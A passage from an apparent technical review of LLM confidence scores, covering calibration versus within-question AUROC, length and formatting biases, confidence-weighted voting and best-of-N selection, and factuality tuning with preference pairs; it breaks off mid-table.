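Confidence equals accuracy in both rows, so the ECE is zero. There are 115 right answers and 85 wrong ones, which make 9,775 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 95 × 80 = 7,600 of them, where it comes from an easy question and the wrong answer from a hard one. The scores tie in 95 × 5 + 20 × 80 = 2,075 pairs. In the other 100, the wrong answer scores higher. The pooled AUROC is:

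$$\frac{7600 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2075}{9775} \approx 0.88$$

This score is excellent by the usual standards but useless for making preference pairs, because all the answers to any one question have the same confidence. The within-question AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example with two questions and ten answers to each, where the pooled AUROC is 0.9 but the AUROC within each question is again 0.5.

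This is possible because calibration constrains only the average accuracy of answers that share a score. One in five of the hard-question answers at 0.20 is right, so the score is calibrated, but it doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studied the resulting error, called grouping loss, in image and language classifiers. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applied the idea to language models.

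Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled AUROC into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question, and it is usually tiny. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on mathematics and science questions, about 99% of the right–wrong pairs combined answers to different questions. With λ at 0.01, improving the within-question AUROC from chance (0.5) to perfect (1) would raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.005.

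Bulut also gives a real case that is worse than the invented one, using 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each solution by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. The pooled AUROC was 0.873, even though this score ranks every wrong attempt above every right one whenever a problem has both. Most problems had only two attempts, and when one was right and the other wrong, the right one scored 0 (because the other had failed) and the wrong one scored 1. Preference pairs built from this score would have the label reversed whenever one solution was right and the other wrong.

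A model's confidence usually reflects more than how difficult the question is. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), verbalized confidence still had an AUROC of 0.74 when comparing only attempts at equally difficult questions. But Zhou and colleagues found that token-based scores were generally better at identifying which questions a model would get right than at picking the right answer to a given question.

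### How discrimination becomes label accuracy

Suppose a developer draws two independent answers to a question that the model gets right with probability *p*. Both answers are right with probability *p*², both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)², and exactly one is right with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Correctness determines which answer to prefer only in this last case, a mixed pair.

In a mixed pair, the confidence label is correct if the right answer has the higher score. If the scores tie and the developer chooses at random, the label is correct half the time. So, for a question *x*:

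$$\Pr(\text{correct label} \mid \text{mixed pair}) = \Pr(s^+ > s^- \mid x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^- \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the AUROC formula restricted to one question. The chance of a correct label on a mixed pair is therefore the within-question AUROC, and the label flip rate is one minus that. The last column of this table shows the share of all pairs whose labels would be reversed if the within-question AUROC were 0.6.

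| Accuracy *p* | Both right | Both wrong | Mixed | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 90.25% | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 64% | 32% | 12.8% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 12.8% |
| 0.95 | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 3.8% |

To find the share of mixed pairs in a whole dataset, the developer has to calculate 2*p*(1 − *p*) for each question and average the results. In the easy-and-hard example, the shares are 9.5% and 32%, which average about 21%. Applying the formula to the overall accuracy of 57.5% would give 49%, more than twice the true share. Questions with accuracy near 50% also produce more mixed pairs than very easy or very hard ones, so they affect the overall label accuracy more. Zhou and colleagues' within-question AUROC weights all questions equally, so it may differ somewhat from the label accuracy of a real dataset.

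The derivation also assumes that the developer picks pairs without looking at the scores. Pairing only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers selects wide gaps in confidence. If wider gaps are more reliable, those labels will be more accurate than the AUROC implies.

Ranking by confidence also labels a preferred answer when both answers are right or both are wrong. At 20% accuracy, twice as many pairs contain two wrong answers as contain one right and one wrong. When both answers are wrong, training favors whatever gave one of them higher confidence, which could be its wording or length.

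### Miscalibration that changes the order

It helps to think of a score as the sum of two parts:

$$s(y) = e(y) + b(y)$$

The part *e*(*y*) reflects evidence that answer *y* is correct, and *b*(*y*) is a bias. A bias that both answers in a pair share cancels in the comparison, but one that differs between them can reverse the order. Suppose *e* is 0.70 for a plain answer and 0.62 for a neatly formatted one. If the formatting adds a bias of 0.10, the formatted answer scores 0.72 and ranks higher.

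Style can introduce this kind of bias into scores based on token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tokens in the output of five reasoning models by type. Punctuation and formatting, mathematical symbols, and digits had higher average certainty than ordinary words. In words of several tokens, the later tokens had higher certainty than the first, probably because the beginning of a word leaves few ways to finish it. An answer full of formulas can therefore score higher than a prose answer with equally good reasoning. Excluding the later tokens of words did not consistently improve the rankings.

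Answer length also biases confidence scores. Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens favors short answers, and averaging them to correct for this can introduce a bias toward long ones. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), the average log-probability of a token rose by about 0.15 for every ten positions after the twentieth. Longer answers contain more of these late tokens, so their averages are higher.

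Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found a related bias among answers to the same problem. They collected 20 solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems and kept the five that a small model gave the highest average log-probability. The kept solutions had longer reasoning steps than the rejected ones, because the first token of a step tends to be improbable and a long step dilutes its effect on the average. The first token is improbable because the reasoning could go in many directions at that point. In one example, an eight-token step had an average log-probability of −2.15 and a 67-token step had −0.41, although both began with a very unlikely token.

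They tried two corrections. One left the first token of each step out of the average, and the other used regression to estimate and remove its influence. Models trained on the resulting selections were more accurate than models trained on selections from the best earlier method, by an average of 6.28% and 9.08%. The selected examples were for ordinary fine-tuning, not preference pairs, and the model that scored the solutions had not written them, but ranking answers by average log-probability works the same way in either case.

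Removing every effect of length could also discard useful information. Althoubi found that output length alone separated right from wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.93 across eight models. Some of that separation probably reflects differences in difficulty between problems, because the figures pool answers across them.

Overconfidence varies with topic as well. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, models stated 88% confidence on average, and their overconfidence differed between question sets and grew with task difficulty. Two short answers to the same question usually share a topic and difficulty, so this bias mostly cancels when they are compared. It matters more for long answers, since two long answers to the same prompt can cover different subjects.

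### Ties

Rescaling confidence scores with a strictly increasing function preserves the order of the answers, but rounding can lose it by giving different answers the same score. Verbalized confidence is prone to such ties. Dai and Wang asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The three most frequent numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

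Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. If two answers each had an independent 68.4% chance of scoring 100, both would do so in about 47% of pairs (0.684²). Answers to the same question would probably tie even more often, since they share its difficulty. A developer can discard the tied pairs or break the ties at random, which would mislabel about half of the tied pairs where one answer is right and the other is wrong.

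Recalibration cannot separate tied scores, because any function of the score gives them the same new value. Asking for confidence on a different scale can help a little. For every model Dai and Wang tested, ratings were more informative about correctness, relative to task performance, on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100.

Token probabilities can also bunch near the top of the scale. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a puzzle task in which the probabilities of a model's chosen actions averaged 0.97, but only 53% of the actions were right, for an ECE of 0.44. Bunched probabilities can still be ranked. For example, 0.9990 and 0.9985 tie only if the developer or the service rounds them.

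### Averages over claims

A developer who wants one score for a biography may average the model's confidence over all the claims in it. Ranking biographies by this average can put them in the wrong order, even if the confidence scores order the claims correctly within each kind.

Suppose a model assigns an average confidence of 0.9 to its claims about dates, but only 60% of them are correct, and an average of 0.7 to its claims about places, of which 80% are correct. Biography A contains eight claims about dates and two about places, and biography B contains two about dates and eight about places.

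| Biography | Average confidence | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A: eight dates, two places | 0.86 | 64% |
| B: two dates, eight places | 0.74 | 76% |

Ranking by average confidence puts A, the less accurate biography, first. Training on many such pairs would teach the model to write more dates and fewer places, because that raises average confidence without making any claim more reliable.

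Rescaling every claim's score in the same way can also change the order of averages. Two claims with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.50, and two claims at 0.55 average 0.55, so the second pair ranks higher. Squaring the scores changes the averages to 0.41 and about 0.30, so the first pair ranks higher. Only rescalings that multiply every score by the same positive number, or add the same constant, are sure to preserve the order. Temperature scaling preserves it for Zhou and colleagues' preferred score, the gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely token and a much less likely one, because it divides every gap by the same number.

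### Questions with several correct answers

Agreement scores have another problem when a question has more than one correct answer. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built a set of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. Many questions followed a template, such as asking for one person who received a certain award between two years. Widening the range of years allowed more correct answers without changing the type of question. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent.

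| Number of correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement score | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Verbalized confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

The model was right more often when questions had more correct answers, but its confidence fell on all three measures. Agreement fell most because correct samples were split between different correct answers. In an example from the study, 18 of 20 samples are suitable headache drugs, but 12 are ibuprofen and six are acetaminophen, so acetaminophen gets an agreement score of only 0.3.

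Agreement fell more for larger models, by 15.4 percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 5.6 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's broader knowledge, which lets it produce a wider range of correct answers.

When a question has several correct answers, the samples split among them, so each can have a lower agreement score than a wrong answer. A drop in confidence that affected every answer equally would not change their order. Suppose a model is asked to name a drug for headaches, and of 20 samples, five name ibuprofen, five acetaminophen, four aspirin and six an antibiotic, which does not treat headaches. The model is right 70% of the time, yet the antibiotic has the highest agreement score. Ibuprofen also scores higher than aspirin, so training on that pair would narrow the range of answers without making them more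 accurate.

The study proposes fixing this by adding up the token-level probabilities of the sampled answers, so that several correct answers no longer count against one another. On a mixture of all four question types, this method had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement. But it produces one score per question, so it too may work well across a test but cannot rank two answers to the same question.

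### When the value matters

Calibration matters when a developer uses the scores' values as well as their order. For example, filtering out answers with less than 90% confidence should limit errors to 10% of those kept, but only if the confidence is calibrated. Keeping the top 30% of answers instead would select the same ones after any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores, but the developer would not know how many were wrong.

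A well-calibrated confidence score can still be an inefficient filter. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71. Using it to reduce the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers.

Weighting pairs by the gap between their scores also depends on the scores' exact values. A pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.90 has a gap of 0.05, and a pair with scores of 0.60 and 0.50 has a gap of 0.10, so the second pair gets more weight. Cubing all four scores leaves both labels unchanged but makes the gaps about 0.13 and 0.09, so the first pair now gets more weight.

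Comparing scores from different models is riskier still, because it can change the preference labels. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), the average ECE was 0.275 for Qwen models and 0.565 for Llama models, and combinations of model and test ranged from 0.018 to 0.899. If two models each answer a prompt and rate their own answers, the more overconfident model's answers will be preferred too often. To prevent this, the developer would have to calibrate both models on questions with known answers, or have a single model score all the candidates.

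*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the internal confidence behind a given confidence phrase changed with the task and its difficulty. The order of the phrases was somewhat more stable, so "almost certain" may still indicate more confidence than "likely" even when neither corresponds to a fixed probability.

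## Can confidence pick the right answer among several to the same question?

A model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones to the same question more often than chance, but usually not by much. In the studies below, when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, most confidence scores rank the right one higher 50% to 70% of the time. When answers are short enough that identical ones can be counted, picking the most common answer usually works about as well as picking the one with the highest confidence, or better.

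### An early negative result

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, asked whether language models are better at choosing among their own answers than at producing one. They ran 14 models, including several LLaMA models and GPT-4-turbo, on up to four tests covering school mathematics, trivia, common misconceptions and open-ended instructions. The comparison had three steps:

1. The model wrote several answers to a question, with enough randomness that they could differ.
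2. The researchers scored one of those answers at random. The average over all questions was the generation score.
3. The model read all its answers and picked the best one. The average score of its picks was the discrimination score.

Models' picks among their own answers mostly didn't clearly beat random picks, which suggests that the models didn't judge their answers well. On average, their picks scored 0.76 percentage points lower than random ones on the mathematics test GSM8K, 0.99 lower on TriviaQA and 0.06 higher on TruthfulQA, a test of misconceptions. The TriviaQA average was negative because of one result, a drop of 16.9 points for LLaMA-2 7B, and would be about +0.2 without it. The only statistically significant gains were on TriviaQA, 3.2 points for LLaMA-2 70B and 2.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

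Jiang and colleagues tried better prompts on three LLaMA-2 chat models, but these helped little. Scoring each answer separately and taking the highest, which is closer to how a developer would build preference pairs, gave similar results to showing the model all the answers at once. When the researchers replaced wrong trivia answers with correct answers to unrelated questions, the models' picks were much better than random. The models could reject obviously irrelevant answers but not the plausible wrong answers they had generated themselves.

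These small differences are compatible with some ability to discriminate, because choosing can only help when the candidates include both right and wrong answers. With two candidates, the gain over a random pick is:

$$\text{gain} = m\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here *m* is the share of questions with one right and one wrong candidate, and *a* is how often the model picks the right one in those cases. If *m* is 20% and *a* is 62%, the gain is 2.4 points. Weak discrimination would therefore produce results much like the better ones in the study, but it would not explain the losses, such as the 5.9 points LLaMA-2 70B Chat lost on GSM8K.

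The strongest models in the study had small gains on nearly every test, which suggests that discrimination improves with capability. But GPT-4-turbo's gains of 0.2 to 1.7 points were not statistically significant, and all 14 models are now old.

### Measuring the order directly

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, avoided this problem by counting only pairs that contain a right and a wrong answer to the same question. They call the result within-question discrimination (WQD):

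$$\text{WQD} = \frac{\sum_q \sum_{y^+ \in R_q^+} \sum_{y^- \in R_q^-} \mathbb{1}[\,s(y^+) > s(y^-)\,]}{\sum_q |R_q^+|\,|R_q^-|}$$

*R*_q⁺ and *R*_q⁻ are the sets of right and wrong answers to question *q*, and *s* is the confidence score. The denominator is the number of right–wrong pairs, and the numerator is the number of those pairs in which the right answer scores higher. WQD gives the most weight to questions with accuracy near 50%, as does a preference dataset that keeps every pair.

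The researchers sampled 30 answers with reasoning per question from nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH (a harder mathematics test), MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of varied reasoning tasks). The table gives averages over all models and tests. Its last column shows how many samples an ordinary majority vote needed to match a confidence-weighted vote over 10 samples.

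| Confidence score | WQD | ECE | Samples to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.005 | 11.1 |
| Verbalized, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.046 | 14.4 |
| Answer probability, adjusted for length | 59.0% | 0.090 | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 0.030 | 18.6 |

P(True) ordered the answers best, but a developer who used it to label these pairs would still reverse about 38% of them. The best-calibrated score, the verbalized 0 or 1, barely beat chance. (The formula gives no credit for ties, which a two-valued score must produce often, so the calculation behind the 52.2% probably gave ties half credit or broke them at random.)

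WQD for P(True) was above 50% in all 36 combinations of model and test, ranging from 53.5% for Qwen2.5-72B on BIG-Bench Hard to 81.4% for a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K. Larger models were not reliably better, and the middle-sized model in each of the three model families had the highest average.

When Taubenfeld and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by the gap between their P(True) confidence scores, the share ranked in the right order rose almost steadily with the gap. This supports pairing only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, or dropping pairs with close scores, although the analysis covers only Gemma 2 9B on MATH.

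Low P(True) scores partly reflect visible carelessness. Two doctoral students read 90 answers to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the confidence scores or the correct answers. They found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the answers with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. Low confidence was most closely linked to unfinished calculations and to solutions that matched none of the available options, signs that a wrong answer with tidy reasoning would not show.

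### Letting confidence weight the vote

Majority voting samples several answers and returns the most common one. Taubenfeld and colleagues changed it so that more confident samples count for more. Sample *i* gets a weight *w*_i, and the answer with the largest total weight wins:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} w_i$$

A very high temperature *T* gives all the votes equal weight, while at a very low one the most confident sample alone determines the answer. The researchers chose *T* for each model and score using the known answers to a tenth of the questions.

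In theory, even modest weighting of votes can help a lot. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time. A plain majority vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. If every right answer counted double, fewer than 10 samples would be enough.

The real gains were smaller. With P(True), a weighted vote over 10 samples was as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6, so it needed 46% fewer samples. But with 10 samples each, weighting raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, for example from 70% to about 70.8%. The accuracy of a majority vote rises slowly after the first few samples, so matching even a small gain takes many more samples. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. Using confidence only when the vote was tied raised accuracy by 0.7% with 10 samples, and by 1.3% out of a possible 1.6% with five.

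Picking the single answer with the highest P(True) out of 10 was 4.5% less accurate than majority voting, and only about as accurate as a vote over 5.4 samples. The number of samples that support an answer is itself evidence, but this method ignores it, so one unusually high score can decide the result.

Weighted voting depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. On a scale from 0 to 100 with *T* = 1, an answer rated 95 gets about 148 times the weight of one rated 90. With that setting, accuracy fell to 1.4% below that of majority voting.

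### Self-certainty and the best of 64

Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token distributions lie from uniform. For an answer of *n* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* possible tokens, the formula is:

$$\text{self-certainty}(y) = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V \cdot p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

Self-certainty is 0 if the model gives every token the same probability at each step, and it rises as the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) used it to choose among up to 64 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. In their data, it was less biased toward long answers than average log-probability or entropy.

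They also tried a ranked vote, which sorts the *N* samples by self-certainty, highest first, and gives (*N* − *r* + 1)^*p* votes to the sample in place *r*. Setting *p* to 0 gives a plain majority vote, and raising it favors the most certain samples. The table shows accuracy in percent, with *p* = 1.2 for the ranked vote. In CRUXEval, the model predicts the output of short programs.

| Test (samples) | One answer | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Ranked vote |
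|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math (32) | 17.66 | 22.01 | 26.25 | 26.69 |
| GSM8K (64) | 82.08 | 88.90 | 90.99 | 90.95 |
| MATH (64) | 49.09 | 56.70 | 63.40 | 64.10 |
| CRUXEval (64) | 42.93 | 45.83 | 50.42 | 50.85 |

The most certain answer was better than a single answer on all four tests, but worse than the majority answer. Adding self-certainty to the vote helped slightly, raising the average from 56.15% for the majority vote to 56.51% for the ranked vote across these four settings and four others with only eight samples. Kang and colleagues compared several values of *p* on the same tests, so this small gain may be slightly overstated. The order was the same for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which in a single run on medium-difficulty MATH problems scored 81.4% with one answer, 84.1% with the most certain of 64 and 87.6% with the majority answer.

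One variant grouped the samples by final answer and returned the answer with the highest average self-certainty, regardless of how many samples gave it. On MATH, its accuracy fell from 46.9% with eight samples to 32.9% with 64, compared with 49.1% for a single answer. An answer that appears once can be chosen because of one high score, while the average for a common answer stays close to the typical score. Drawing more samples produces more of these rare answers, most of which are wrong.

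On GSM8K, using self-certainty to choose among 64 answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 6.8 points over a single answer. In the 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, the closely related LLaMA-3 8B Instruct gained 1.0 point when it picked from its own answers. Because the models are so similar, most of the difference is probably due to the method of choosing and the number of candidates. The later results show that choosing by a model's token probabilities can beat a random pick, but not that newer models have become good at comparing their answers when asked.

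### Confidence that rises during a solution

Averaging confidence over a whole solution hides how it changes along the way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, sampled 512 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from four open models. They divided every solution into ten equal parts and measured confidence in each part by how concentrated the token probabilities were. Confidence rose more from the first part to the last in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, where it sometimes fell.

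Some of this contrast may come from differences between problems. A problem that a model always solves contributes only to the average for correct solutions, so this average may include more easy problems.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then built the rise into a vote. A solution's score is its average confidence plus β times the increase from start to finish, and an answer's total is:

$$R(a) = n_a^{\alpha} \cdot \bar{s}_a$$

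Here *n*_a is the number of solutions that reach answer *a* and *s̄*_a is their average score. Values of α below 1 reduce the influence of the count. The researchers report better accuracy than majority voting and earlier confidence-weighted votes on four sets of competition problems. The method still counts votes, and it needs a few problems with known answers to set β, so its success does not show that confidence alone is a good way to choose an answer.

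### Thirty-two answers and an oracle

A more demanding test compares each method with an oracle, an imaginary selector that picks a right answer whenever the samples contain one. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, using four sets of short factual questions.

Their confidence score came from a probe that, like Kumaran's, reads the model's hidden states (its internal activations), rather than from asking the model how sure it is. The probe read the hidden state just after the reasoning and just before the final answer. The score still depended on outside labels, because the researchers trained the probe on answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions that another model had already marked as right or wrong.

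For each question, Xi and colleagues sampled 32 answers and took the one with the highest probe score. The table shows the share of questions each method got right.

| Test | Model | Top probe score | Majority vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.879 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral-3-8B | 0.717 | 0.728 | 0.844 |
| EntityQuestions | Qwen3-14B | 0.315 | 0.306 | 0.447 |
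| EntityQuestions | Ministral-3-8B | 0.231 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| NQ-open | Qwen3-14B | 0.458 | 0.492 | 0.695 |
| NQ-open | Ministral-3-8B | 0.406 | 0.405 | 0.631 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-14B | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.246 |
| SimpleQA | Ministral-3-8B | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.262 |

The probe led in three rows and majority voting in five, mostly by less than a point. Both scored far below the oracle. For Qwen on NQ-open, the probe chose a wrong answer on almost 24% of questions even though a right one was among the samples.

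For Qwen on TriviaQA, the gap between the probe and the oracle grew from 2.4 points with two samples to 10.1 points with 32. Going from 16 to 32 samples raised the oracle's score from 0.860 to 0.879 but left the probe's at 0.778.

The probe did badly at picking the right answer among several to the same question because it mainly detects which questions the model can answer. On TriviaQA, its AUROC for Qwen was 0.948 when the answers to all questions were pooled, but 0.743 within questions. Over the four tests together, its within-question AUROC was only 0.650.

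An AUROC of 0.65 helps in choosing between two answers, but it rarely identifies a single right answer among many. Suppose only one of 32 answers is right, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The right answer has a 65% chance of outscoring any particular wrong one, but only about a 9% chance of outscoring all 31. A majority vote will usually miss it too, since it appears only once. A right answer that rare may also be a lucky guess, in which case the model has no more evidence for it than for the others. The oracle counts such guesses as successes, so a better ranking may not be able to close part of the gap.

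Jiang and colleagues point out that preference data does not require finding the single best answer. They are discussing training methods that pair a model's highest-rated answer with its lowest-rated one, where only the order of those two matters. But if the top answer is wrong, the pair either ranks it above a correct answer or contains two wrong answers. The probe's scores for Qwen on NQ-open would put a wrong answer on top for 54% of questions.

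Improving the model's stated confidence did not close the gap with the oracle. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to state confidence closer to the probe's scores, using a method covered later, then sampled 16 answers to each TriviaQA question. The most confident answer was right 77.8% of the time, the majority answer 78.6% and the winner of a confidence-weighted vote 79.1%, compared with 87.2% for the oracle. The weighted vote's lead over the majority answer was small enough to be noise.

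### When every candidate is wrong

No ranking can help if none of the candidates is right. Qwen gave no right answer in 32 attempts for 12% of its TriviaQA questions and 75% of its SimpleQA questions.

The scores may not reveal when nearly all of a model's answers to a question are wrong. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. On questions where its most common answer was the same wrong option in every order, only about 4% of its answers were right, but its stated confidence averaged 0.89 and the probe's score averaged 0.67. A filter that discarded answers with confidence below 0.6 would keep most of these questions if their scores were close to the averages. A developer would need to add a right answer from another source, such as a stronger model or a search, or check the answers against an outside source.

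### Easy, hard, short and reasoned answers

Confidence tends to rank answers better on tasks where the model is fairly competent. The next table shows Qwen3-14B's within-question AUROC on Xi and colleagues' factual tests, using 10 answers to each of 1,000 questions per test. The "Mixed" column counts the questions that received both right and wrong answers, because this AUROC can only be measured on those.

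| Test | Accuracy | Mixed | Stated confidence | Agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 266 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.743 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 361 | 0.558 | 0.610 | 0.587 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 234 | 0.601 | 0.683 | 0.700 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 158 | 0.576 | 0.512 | 0.561 |

All three scores were close to chance on SimpleQA. But accuracy does not fully explain how well the scores worked, because each did better on EntityQuestions than on NQ-open, where Qwen was more accurate. Ministral's results were similar, with stated confidence at 0.585 on TriviaQA and 0.487 on SimpleQA.

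Stated confidence was the weakest of the three scores in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. Del and colleagues found that it predicted whether a model's most common answer was right better than agreement did, given the same number of samples. But they compared answers to different questions, and used other tasks and models. Counting how often each answer appears seems to be a better way to choose among answers to one factual question.

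Confidence also ranked answers better on easier reasoning tests. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' results, P(True) averaged 67.7% on GSM8K, 64.2% on MATH, 59.7% on MMLU-Pro and 57.4% on BIG-Bench Hard. The two studies used different models and scores, so these figures can't show whether reasoning answers are easier to rank than short factual ones. They are consistent with Bahuguna's result on graduate-level science, where confidence barely separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

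Ordering answers well is less useful on easy tasks, because there are few errors left to correct. With 10 samples, P(True) weighting improved accuracy over a majority vote by 0.6% on GSM8K and 2.0% on MATH, although P(True) ordered GSM8K answers better. Very hard tasks produce many errors but few right answers to prefer, and confidence is a weak signal for finding them. Questions of medium difficulty give the most pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and confidence helps at least somewhat in telling the two apart.

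A plain majority vote is little use for choosing among computer programs, because two correct programs rarely have identical text. On LiveCodeBench, a test of code generation, Kang and colleagues found that choosing the program with the highest self-certainty beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. This held for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the results improved with more samples.

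## What does training on confidence rankings do to factual writing?

Training on confidence rankings makes factual writing more accurate, mostly by removing errors, but it often removes correct facts too. In the first full test, published in November 2023, training on labels checked against Wikipedia removed about as many errors from biographies as training on confidence rankings did, and it also added correct facts. Newer confidence methods have narrowed the gap between the two approaches in some tests, but methods that check claims against an outside source still give the best balance of accuracy and detail.

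A biography mixes true and false claims, so the usual approach is to score the claims one by one and combine the results.

### How factuality tuning works

Tian and colleagues ran the 2023 test on short biographies and answers to medical questions. Their method, factuality tuning, has five steps:

1. A model writes ten biographies of each of 296 people, or six answers to each of 900 medical questions.
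2. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims from each text and turns each one into a question with as little ambiguity as possible. For the claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello, "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" would be too vague. It could draw "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, which would look like doubt about his instrument.
3. The agreement score of the most common answer among 20 samples becomes the claim's score, and the average over all the claims is the text's score.
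4. Every two texts written for the same prompt form a preference pair, unless their scores tie.
5. After ordinary fine-tuning on all the sampled texts, DPO trains the model on the pairs.

As a formula, the score of a text *y* is:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|C(y)|}\sum_{c \in C(y)} \max_a \frac{n_a(q_c)}{20}$$

Here *C*(*y*) is the set of claims in the text, *q_c* is the question made from claim *c*, and *n_a*(*q_c*) is the number of samples that answer that question with *a*. At 45 pairs per person, the 296 people give up to 13,320 pairs.

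For comparison, Tian and colleagues also labelled the texts with FActScore, an automatic checker. GPT-3.5 again extracts the claims, and a small Llama model trained for fact-checking classifies each one as supported by Wikipedia or not. Each text's score is the share of supported claims, and the rest of the process is the same.

Llama-1-7B generated all the candidate texts and confidence samples, even when the model being trained was Llama-2-7B. The Llama-2 results therefore show the effect of training on a closely related model's confidence, which may differ from Llama-2's own.

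### A false claim can get a high score

The method scores a claim by the share of sampled answers in the largest group, even if those answers contradict the claim. Suppose a biography gives Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace as New York, and 15 of the 20 sampled answers give Paris. The false claim scores 0.75, the same as "born in Paris" would. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) criticize the method in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* because the score depends only on the question, not on the claim.

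Two biographies that cover the same subjects but contradict each other should therefore tie. If every question gets a fresh set of samples, their scores will differ by chance (a share of 0.75 estimated from 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.10), so which biography is labeled as preferred will be nearly random.

The score can still rank biographies that cover different topics. If 75% of sampled answers name Paris as the birthplace, about three in four biographies that mention a birthplace should also name Paris. A biography that covers topics on which the sampled answers mostly agree is likely to state the model's most common answers, which are often right. Training on these labels should mainly steer the model toward topics it knows, and do less to correct what it writes about any one topic.

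The method relies substantially on GPT-3.5 to produce claims and questions. Tian and colleagues also tried a version that uses a small classifier to pick out names and other entities, then has the model regenerate each one. With 12 samples per item, biographies were 69.3% correct with this version and 84.0% correct with GPT-3.5's claims and questions. Both versions scored 67.3% on medical questions.

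When GPT-3.5 also grouped the answers, the biographies scored 79.4%, compared with 84.0% when a simple program did the grouping by checking whether two answers contained the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the". Tian and colleagues suspect that the program's errors all go in one direction, while GPT-3.5's go both ways. That would allow the program to produce better labels even if its matching is less accurate.

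### Confidence labels against Wikipedia labels

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with average counts of facts per text. The chat model is Meta's own version of Llama-2, trained on human preferences.

| Task | Training | Correct facts | Errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
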